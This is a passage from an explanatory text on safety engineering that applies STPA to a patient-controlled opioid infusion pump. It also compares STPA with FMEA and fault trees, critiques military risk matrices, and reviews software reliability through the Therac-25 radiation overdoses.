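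STAMP is more useful to engineers than Perrow's theory because they can redesign a control loop. In hindsight, JPL thought the lander's software should not have read the sensors above 40 metres. That change would have removed the dangerous interaction. But engineers can control only the interactions they think of, and Perrow claims that some systems will always have others. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many dangerous interactions a good analysis can find.

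### STPA, step 1: losses and hazards

Leveson built systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on STAMP to find hazards before an accident. STPA has four steps. An infusion pump is a good subject for it because many people and organisations affect what the pump does.

The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an accident, a failed mission or a leak of private data. For the pump, the team might choose three losses: the drug injures or kills the patient, the patient suffers untreated pain, or the drug harms someone else.

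The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- The patient receives opioid faster than they can tolerate.
- The patient receives less opioid than they need.
- Someone other than the patient can get at the opioid.

Leveson and Thomas advise teams to keep this list to no more than about seven to ten hazards and to leave individual parts out of it. They would count "the door clamp sticks open" as a cause of the first hazard. A team that starts with the clamp may never consider the other ways a patient could get too much drug. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because a team reading "the pump delivers an unsafe dose" would not know what to prevent.

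The team restates each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the patient must not receive opioid faster than they can tolerate". The team adds a second constraint in case the first fails. If the patient does receive too much, someone or something must detect it and stop the flow in time.

### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The controllers with the most authority go at the top, arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. The table below shows the four main levels of the pump's diagram.

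| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Releases software, issues warnings | Complaints, returned pumps |
| Hospital | Sets the drug library, chooses bag strengths, installs updates, decides staffing | Incident reports |
| Nurse | Selects the concentration, enters the dose, starts and stops the pump, silences alarms | Screen, alarms, the patient's breathing |
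| Pump software | Runs and stops the motor, sounds alarms | Keypad entries, air sensor, blockage sensor |

A fuller version would add the doctor, who decides the dose, and the regulator, who can order a recall. A diagram in *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) covers software updates, error reports, certification and regulation as well as treatment. On some pumps the patient is also a controller. The open-source painkiller pump specified in *Open PCA Pump Requirements*, for example, lets patients request an extra dose.

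An arrow on the diagram means only that one controller can send a command to another, and the analyst should not assume the recipient will obey. The hospital can tell nurses to check every bag twice, but a nurse with six patients may not have time.

Drawing the diagram can reveal problems before the analysis itself begins. For example, the diagram shows that the pump software gets no feedback about what is in the bag. It also shows that the hospital sends out new drug libraries but gets no feedback about which pumps have received them.

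### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The team then checks each control action for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways. The controller may fail to give the command when the system needs it; give it when it is dangerous; give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The fourth way applies only to actions that continue over time, such as running a motor.

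| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The nurse does not stop the pump when the patient's breathing slows | Too much opioid |
| Not given | The manufacturer does not warn hospitals when it learns that the decimal key wears out | Too much opioid |
| Wrongly given | The nurse starts the pump at a setting of 1 mg/mL when the bag holds 5 mg/mL | Too much opioid |
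| Wrong time or order | The hospital sends 5 mg/mL bags to the ward before the pumps have the new drug library | Too much opioid |
| Wrong duration | The software stops the motor to save the battery while the patient is still at the scanner | Too little opioid |

Each entry names the controller, the action and the circumstances. The circumstances matter because almost any command is safe at some times and dangerous at others. For example, Mars Polar Lander's software should have cut the engines only once the lander was on the ground.

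Leveson and Thomas want the entry to describe the actual state of the system and leave the controller's beliefs for step 4. "The nurse starts the pump at 1 mg/mL, thinking the bag is the usual one" would be a poor entry because it already assumes one explanation.

They also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in that case. Following this advice would have helped with the earlier FMEA of an intravenous pump, in which the row for an incorrect dose ended at the drug library.

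### Step 4: scenarios and a safety requirement

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe control action might happen. One case is the wrong-concentration overdose from the HAZOP example, in which the patient gets 10 mg an hour instead of 2. The library's 8 mg limit does not prevent this, because the software compares the limit with the 2 mg that the nurse typed in.

The nurse's process model may be wrong. The ward has used 1 mg/mL bags for years, but the pharmacy runs short and sends up stronger ones with similar labels. It is dark, and the nurse assumes the new bag is the same as the last.

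Information may also be missing. The pharmacist adds the 5 mg/mL bag to the drug library, and a technician sends the update to all the pumps. One pump is switched off in a storeroom and does not receive it. When that pump goes back into use, 1 mg/mL is the only concentration on its screen, and the nurse selects it. The hospital could not have known that the pump's library was out of date, because the manufacturer did not design the pumps to report which library they were using.

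The same overdose can happen if the nurse gives the correct command but the pump does not carry it out. Suppose the nurse changes a bag mid-infusion and selects 5 mg/mL, but the software keeps the old rate until someone presses a second key. Leveson and Thomas have analysts look for such cases separately, because a list of unsafe control actions does not include them.

Hospitals do make this kind of mistake. Drug Topics' *USP Drug Safety Review* describes a nurse who noticed, while clearing up, that the amount of morphine left in a bag did not match the pump's figures. Someone had set the pump to 1 mg/mL instead of 0.1 mg/mL. The case comes from a review of 5,377 records, from 1998 to August 2003, of errors involving pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers. The error had caused harm in 425 of the records (7.9%).

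The simplest way to get a requirement is to turn the unsafe control action around: the nurse must not start the pump when the selected concentration differs from the one in the bag. But a tired nurse with the wrong idea of what is in the bag cannot reliably follow that rule. The scenarios suggest a better requirement, this time for the pump:

> The pump shall not start an infusion until it has received the bag's concentration from a source other than the nurse's selection, and the two values match.

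A tester can check this by hanging a 5 mg/mL bag, selecting 1 mg/mL and seeing whether the motor stays off. The requirement leaves the designers free to choose a solution, such as a barcode reader or a chip in the bag.

The team then has to run the new requirement through the analysis. If the nurse has the right bag but its label is torn, the pump will not start and the patient will be in pain, which is the second hazard on the list. The pump probably needs an override that requires a second nurse. The requirement also does not protect against a pharmacist putting a 1 mg/mL label on a 5 mg/mL bag, because the two values would then match and both be wrong. The hospital still needs a way to see which pumps have missed an update.

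### How STPA compares with FMEA and fault trees

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods had found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. They also say that it took much less time and money.

The one controlled experiment described here supports the first claim better than the second. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 engineering and computing students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to find as many software safety requirements as they could.

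| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time, minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The groups using STPA reported about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA but took 23% longer, so they reported only about 10% more per minute. The students had a 120-minute limit, so the STPA groups may have stopped because they ran out of time.

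The three shares in the top row add up to 100%, so they divide the groups' pooled output among the methods. They do not measure how many of the systems' real hazards each group found, and a group could raise its share by writing down more requirements, important or not. Each figure is also an average of just three group reports. The row for types is more informative because a group could not raise its score there by listing ten versions of the same problem. On that measure, STPA was only modestly ahead of FMEA.

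Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no significant difference in how easy the students thought the methods were to use or understand. The students rated STPA as more applicable to the task than FMEA, but not more applicable than fault trees.

Case studies can show how a method works on a realistic design, though they are weaker as comparisons. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA and ARP 4761, an aircraft safety assessment process that includes FMEA and fault trees, to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Using STPA, they found hazards that ARP 4761 had left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, however, so the result would be more convincing if people with no stake in either method reproduced it.

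Critics of STPA also cite examples. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system safety mailing list, points to the computer scientist Daniel Jackson's 2010 reanalysis of an example in Leveson's book. Jackson used Alloy, a language for building and checking models of software, and found some things that STPA had missed. The writer's group had earlier analysed a pressure vessel's control loops, without using STPA, and drawn a more complete version of a well-known fault tree for the vessel.

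This is fairly good evidence for adding STPA to the analysis of a system that depends heavily on software and people, but much weaker evidence for dropping FMEA. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the pump's clamp spring wears out can find out more directly by starting with the spring, as FMEA does.

### Objections to STPA

Safety managers often object that STPA does not rank hazards by probability. A hospital group with money for three changes to its pumps wants to know which three will prevent the most harm, and it can't work that out from a list of scenarios. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson replies that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Records cover only past systems, and engineers usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough. Even if the design stays the same, people may use it differently. Leveson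 and Thomas suggest ranking STPA results by the losses they lead to, which is possible because analysts link every result to a loss.

The reply is convincing for new software, since nobody can look up how often programmers will leave a sentence out of a specification. It is less convincing for a fleet of 1,000 pumps giving 200,000 infusions a year, because the hospital group can count how often batteries run flat or alarms fail. Ranking by loss alone also puts every scenario that could kill a patient at the top of the list, however unlikely. A team can use STPA to find the hazards and add probabilities where it has good records.

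Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but that claim covers only the types. An analyst still has to think of the circumstances and causes, and can fill in all four columns while missing the one case that matters. The AI models mentioned earlier all used STPA, yet they varied greatly in thoroughness. An STPA team working on Mars Polar Lander would have asked what could make the software record a touchdown in mid-air. Without someone who knew about the leg tests, the team might have answered "a faulty sensor" and moved on.

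Leveson's colleague John Thomas has tried to reduce this dependence. His *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios, for beginners who get stuck, and a way to review the set for gaps. A fixed structure should help a reviewer see where an analyst stopped early. But it cannot supply facts about the system that no participant knows, so the choice of participants matters at least as much.

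The method also produces a lot of output. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* covers a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. The analysts identified 21 control actions and derived 108 unsafe ones, about five for each. Generating them took three online meetings with clinical staff, followed by further refinement and an in-person review. At the same rate, the pump's 14 or so control actions would give about 70 unsafe ones, each with several scenarios to investigate. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* likewise warns analysts to expect more variables than with traditional methods.

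Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail later. For example, a team can treat all the nurses on a ward as one controller, and leave out individual buttons until it knows which commands matter. They also recommend starting before the design is fixed, so that the results can help the team choose between designs. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. If so, some of the extra output is hazards that older methods would have missed. But a team still has to read all of it, and a hospital that has only two afternoons for the analysis should probably begin with the nurse and the pump software, then work upwards to the hospital and the manufacturer.

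## Rating the severity and probability of each hazard

By now the pump's hazard log could hold several dozen entries, too many for the manufacturer to work on at once. Engineers rate each entry by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. The ratings help them decide which hazards to work on first, and later the same ratings determine how senior a manager must be to accept the remaining risk.

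### The tables in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense uses four severity categories. An accident falls in a category if it has any one of the results listed for that category, so an accident that kills one person and damages nothing is Catastrophic.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
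| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

There are six levels of probability. The figures in the last column come from an appendix that offers them as an example.

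| Level | In the life of one item | Across a fleet | Example figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | Happens continuously | 0.1 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
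| E Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 0.000001 |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. Engineers write the combination as a code, so 1A means Catastrophic and Frequent.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
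| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium risk unless engineers eliminate it. The Department does not accept warnings, training or protective equipment as grounds for assigning level F, the probability level for eliminated hazards.

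### Two pump hazards, before and after a control

A probability needs a denominator, such as one flight, one year or the life of one item, and the choice can change the rating. A fatal fault that occurs once in a million infusions is Remote per infusion, which makes its risk Serious. But each pump gives 2,000 infusions over its ten-year life, so the chance of the fault in that time is 0.002, which is Occasional and makes the risk High. The Department lets each programme choose the denominator but requires it to record the numerical definitions it uses. The ratings below use the life of one pump.

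Entry H-07 in the log is a door clamp that sticks open and lets the bag empty into the vein. It has no initial risk rating yet. Suppose the engineers estimate that this hazard would kill a patient once in 500,000 infusions. They then consider a tube that seals itself when it leaves the pump but fails to seal one time in 1,000.

The other hazard is a blocked tube whose alarm doesn't sound, which leaves a patient in pain all night. Lost working days are an awkward measure for people already in hospital, so suppose the manufacturer counts an extra day in hospital instead and rates the harm as Marginal. This failure happens once in 10,000 infusions. Adding a second speaker and a message to the nurses' station makes it fifty times rarer.

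| Hazard | Chance in one pump's life | Rating | Expected cases in the fleet over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clamp sticks open | 0.004 | 1C, High | 4 deaths |
| With self-sealing tube | 0.000004 | 1D, Serious | 0.004 deaths |
| Blockage, silent alarm | 0.2 | 3A, Serious | 200 nights of pain |
| With second speaker and message | 0.004 | 3C, Medium | 4 nights of pain |

The new tube makes the overdose a thousand times less likely, yet the rating falls by only one step. A slightly better spring that cut the chance from 0.004 to 0.0009 would get the same new rating. The wording and the figures can also lead to different ratings, so two honest engineers could rate the same tube differently. With the new tube, 0.004 deaths are expected in the whole fleet. "Unlikely, but possible" is a fair description of that, and it would make the hazard Improbable and its risk Medium.

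### Fault trees

The estimate of one death in 500,000 infusions could come from a fault tree. Engineers start with one accident, the top event, and ask what would directly cause it. They connect these causes with a gate. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. They repeat the question for each event until they reach basic events whose probabilities they can look up or estimate.

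Assume that a nurse opens the pump door once per infusion. The tree for the overdose, with invented figures for each infusion, is:

- **Fatal overdose through the open door** (AND)
  - **Clamp fails to close** (OR)
    - Worn spring: 4 in a million
    - Dried drug in the hinge: 10 in a million
    - Faulty repair: 6 in a million
  - **Nobody notices and pinches the tube in time**: 1 in 10

If the events are independent, the arithmetic for two events under an AND gate and three under an OR gate is

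$$P_{\text{AND}} = P_1 \times P_2 \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-P_1)(1-P_2)(1-P_3)$$

For small probabilities, the OR formula gives almost the same answer as addition, so the clamp fails in about 4 + 10 + 6 = 20 infusions per million. Multiplying by 1 in 10 gives 2 per million, or 1 in 500,000.

The self-sealing tube adds a third event under the top AND gate, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which lowers the probability of the accident to 2 in a billion. Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident. Each set now has three events, where before the change it had two, such as a worn spring and an inattentive nurse. If a set had only one event, a single failure could kill someone.

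The multiplication is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that none makes another more likely. Suppose the dried drug that jams the clamp also gums up the seal, so that when the hinge is sticky the seal fails 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. That route alone causes 10 in a million × 1/10 × 1/10, or 100 deaths per billion infusions, and the other two routes add about one more. A single common-cause failure missing from the tree makes the true risk about fifty times the calculated one. The hazard is still rated 1D, Serious, so the mistake would not show up in the matrix either.

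The 1 in 10 estimate for the nurse is doubtful too. It might be reasonable during the day, but not on the night shift, when a nurse is also most likely to fumble a bag change.

### Event trees and probabilistic risk assessment

An event tree, unlike a fault tree, runs forward from something that has gone wrong and branches on whether each safeguard works. For the pump, the starting event is a clamp sticking open, which happens 20,000 times in a billion infusions by the fault tree's estimate.

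| Does the tube seal? | Does the nurse pinch it in time? | Outcome | Times per billion infusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Not needed | No extra drug | 19,980 |
| No | Yes | Small extra dose | 18 |
| No | No | Death | 2 |

Probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees and fault trees. Analysts use event trees to set out the possible sequences and fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch, then add up the estimated frequencies of all the sequences that end in the same harm. In a nuclear plant, a sequence might begin with a burst coolant pipe and branch on whether the reactor shuts down, the emergency cooling starts and the containment building holds. Analysts can then estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged and how much radioactive material would escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made such an assessment part of the application to certify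 a new reactor design.

The method can change priorities. The first large study of this kind, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government and completed in 1975, drew attention to small leaks and operator errors. Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

Probabilistic risk assessment works less well against people who want to cause harm. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that attackers gather information and compare their options before they act. Unlike a worn spring, someone who wants to steal the opioid looks for the weakest part of the pump. If the manufacturer fits a stronger lock to the door, the thief may cut the tube instead, so the lock raises the probability that the tube will be cut.

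### Failure-rate targets in civil aviation

In aviation, engineers first decide how severe a failure would be, and that severity determines the highest failure rate the regulator will accept. In August 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued *System Safety Assessments*, a rule that standardised these criteria across the systems of large aircraft, including flight controls and engines.

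| Effect of the failure | Term for the permitted probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major: smaller safety margins, more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: much smaller margins, possibly a few deaths | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

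Earlier definitions of "catastrophic" described a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, according to Lectromec's *Principles of EWIS System Safety*, a guide for people who work on aircraft wiring. Sassofia (2024), a training company, explains that, in qualitative terms, a failure is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

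The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from dividing an overall accident objective among failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all systems together. Assuming a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that total. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would meet every individual target but miss the overall objective by a factor of three.

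Nobody can test for a rate this low, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers have to calculate the rate instead, usually with fault trees, and missing a common cause can make the result badly wrong. European regulators add a rule that does not depend on this calculation. As Sassofia describes it, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and design the aircraft to survive the failure. Under that rule, the pump could not have relied on a door clamp alone, and nobody would have needed to estimate how often springs wear out.

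### Cox's case against risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thinks that matrices can do real damage. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also put two hazards in the wrong order. The current military tables do so with these two invented hazards:

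| | Loss | Probability | Rating | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard X | $10 million | 0.0000011 | 1D, Serious | $11 |
| Hazard Y | $900,000 | 0.0099 | 3C, Medium | $8,910 |

Expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability. Hazard Y's expected loss is 810 times hazard X's, but a manager who follows the ratings will spend money on X first.

People may reasonably care more about a disaster than its average cost suggests. The Department's definition of risk allows this, because it does not require multiplying severity by probability. That would justify some extra weight for X, though hardly a factor of 810. It also doesn't explain why the Remote level is so wide that X would keep the same rating if its probability were 0.00099, which would raise its expected loss from $11 to $9,900.

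*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox in which an older edition of the military standard produces a similar reversal. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as Frequent, but an ounce is Negligible and ten pounds is at least Marginal, so the first leak comes out as Medium and the second as High, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week. The example is less damaging to the matrix than it looks, because an engineer could treat the repeated spills as one continuing leak and rate the weekly total, though nothing in the matrix prompts anyone to do so.

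Better thresholds would not solve the problem entirely. On a graph of severity against probability, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, which always cuts across the cells of a matrix because their edges are horizontal and vertical. As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, Cox thought a matrix should at least satisfy weak consistency, which means that every risk in the top level is greater than every risk in the bottom one.

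The 2012 matrix passes that test for financial losses. The smallest risk it can rate High has an expected loss of $10,000 (a $10 million loss at 0.001, or a $1 million loss at 0.01), and every Low risk is below $1,000. The matrix fails Cox's stricter conditions, which would require it to rate every Improbable hazard Low, even catastrophic ones. The Department presumably wanted those catastrophic hazards to stay under review. Most of the confusion is between Serious and Medium, the categories that contain X and Y.

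Risk matrices perform worst when severe accidents are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe an example from Cox. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1, and suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so the matrix rates it Medium, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is rated Low, but its risk is 0.141. Every Medium hazard on this line has a lower risk than every Low one, so a manager would do better to choose between them at random than to use the matrix. Real hazards often follow this pattern to some degree, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

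### What matrices are still good for

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using mostly Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix rated as "low" some risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but it still put the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers got a reversal only after adding invented data points to fill a gap in the middle of the range. They concluded that managers should keep using matrices to inform decisions but should not decide by the matrix alone. The test was fairly undemanding, because the severity scores were themselves judgements on a scale from 10 to 100,000.

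The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the tool for similarly limited jobs. Early in a project, a matrix roughly sorts the hazards by risk, and later it helps decide which manager should review and accept each one. Senior people then see the worst risks without having to read about the minor ones. The Ministry warns against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical target, because the risk within a single cell typically varies by a factor of 100.

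A matrix also leaves a record that other people can challenge. If the log lists H-07 as 1C before the new tube and 1D after it, a reviewer can ask why the engineers chose D. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) uses a modified matrix to rank the results of an STPA of electric air taxis. Even Cox asked only that people use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

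However, that record is easy to manipulate. The UK Ministry of Defence describes "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one hazard into several that each look less risky. The clamp hazard is High at 0.004. If the engineers log it as five separate causes at 0.0008 each, the record shows five Serious entries and no High one, though four patients would still die. Experts who know where the thresholds are may also lower their estimates to avoid management's attention. Labels also vary. A test complex covered by the US Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP* uses "Medium" for the risks the Department calls Serious.

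Ratings are useful for sorting hazards and keeping records, as their defenders argue, but Cox is right that they are a poor guide to spending. A hospital group choosing between the self-sealing tube and the second speaker should compare the four deaths and 196 nights of pain with the cost of each change, because the ratings show only that both changes move a hazard down one level.

### Rating a hazard without data

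A new pump has no accident record. When engineers have no representative figures for how often a hazard occurs, the Department of Defense tells them to rate its probability using verbal descriptions, though they can often do a little better than that.

A record of no failures on an older pump still sets an upper limit on how likely the failure is. If a failure has probability $p$ on each infusion, the chance of seeing none in $n$ infusions is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p$ is $3/n$. Suppose a fleet of older pumps with the same clamp gave 200,000 infusions in a year and nobody died. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 200,000 infusions, or 0.03 over the life of one pump. That would make the hazard Probable and its risk High, so a year without a death cannot justify even an Occasional rating.

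Engineers can also ask several people for a range instead of a single figure, preferably before showing them the matrix. The Ministry suggests drawing the range on the matrix as error bars. Often the decision is the same across the whole range. If the clamp kills between one patient in 5 million infusions and one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths across the fleet is between 0.4 and 20, and the manufacturer should fit a cheap self-sealing tube in either case. Wolters Kluwer advises teams to spend their time mapping out accident scenarios and checking that the critical controls are reliable, rather than debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. Software has no failure rate to look up, so it needs a different approach.

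Missing data are most misleading when a precise-looking number hides them. FMEA teams often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A fatal failure that scores 10 × 2 × 2 gets 40, and a moderate one that scores 4 × 4 × 4 gets 64, so the moderate one ranks higher. Krisper objects that the scores only put things in order, like places in a race, and that multiplying them has no defined meaning. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which uses such scores to compare radiotherapy checks, acknowledges that they are not absolute risks, however exact the calculation. The US military once gave each cell of its risk matrix a number from 1 to 20. The 2012 revision dropped those numbers, according to a defence engineering conference presentation by Gill (2012).

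A reviewer can look for figures with more digits than their sources support, probabilities without a denominator or a range, and a cluster of estimates just below a threshold. The pump's fault tree gives 2 deaths in a billion infusions, but the nurse's 1 in 10 was a guess. If that figure could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 1 in 3, the result ranges from about 0.7 to 7 deaths in a billion, even if the figures for the spring and the seal are correct. Reporting the result as 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ would imply precision that the estimate doesn't have.

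## Handling software and machine-learned parts

Engineers can estimate how often the pump's clamp spring will break because springs wear out and records exist of earlier failures. The pump's software does not wear out, and any fault in it is present in every copy from installation until a programmer changes the code.

### What a software failure rate measures

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain that a program either meets its specification or does not. It seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably and a few of them trigger a fault. Its failure rate therefore depends on how people use it, and can jump when that use changes.

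In the STPA example, one possible fault left the pump at its old flow rate after a bag change until someone pressed a second key. If every nurse on a ward presses that key, the fault never shows. A temporary nurse who trained on another brand might trigger it at every bag change, even though the code is the same.

Other assumptions about hardware can also fail for software. A second spring adds protection because two springs rarely break in the same minute, but a second copy of a program adds none against a programming error because both copies give the same wrong answer to the same input. Software can also meet its specification and still cause an accident, as it probably did on Mars Polar Lander.

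### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses from lawsuits and government records. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

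| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Surgery, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, death after five months |
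| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in a later simulation | Death after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April from complications; already terminally ill |

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread the electrons or the target and filter for X-rays. A third position, used with the beam off, held a mirror and a light for aiming. The main hazard was a powerful beam running with the wrong equipment in its path.

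The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to guard against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had developed the software over several years from code for an older machine.

The operator at Tyler had become a fast typist. In March 1986 she typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software checked for edits only at the start of that period. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

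The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator could not hear or see him.

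AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and practised the edit until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. The failure rate depended partly on typing speed, so it rose as operators gained experience.

A different fault caused the 1987 overdose at Yakima. During set-up, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the aiming position. Nobody has established which faults caused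 the three accidents of 1985.

### The numbers in the fault tree

AECL had produced a fault tree for the machine in March 1983. It left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It included computer failures, but apparently only hardware ones. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

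If the second figure meant errors per hour, AECL should have expected about 0.0015 such errors from all eleven machines running day and night for four years. The Tyler machine alone used X-ray settings for an electron treatment twice in three weeks. The figures may have been reasonable for circuit failures, but a reader who saw a box labelled "computer" would have assumed that the analysis also covered the program.

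A numerical safety claim also delayed the discovery of the problem. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The physicist at the Yakima hospital later cited that claim as a reason the staff had not believed their first patient had received an overdose.

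In a later analysis, AECL used the same figure, 1 in 10,000 per hour, for every software event. Leveson and Turner, in *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, compare this to giving every kind of car breakdown the same failure rate. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code, who found no errors in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy. But the code was too complex to inspire much confidence, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

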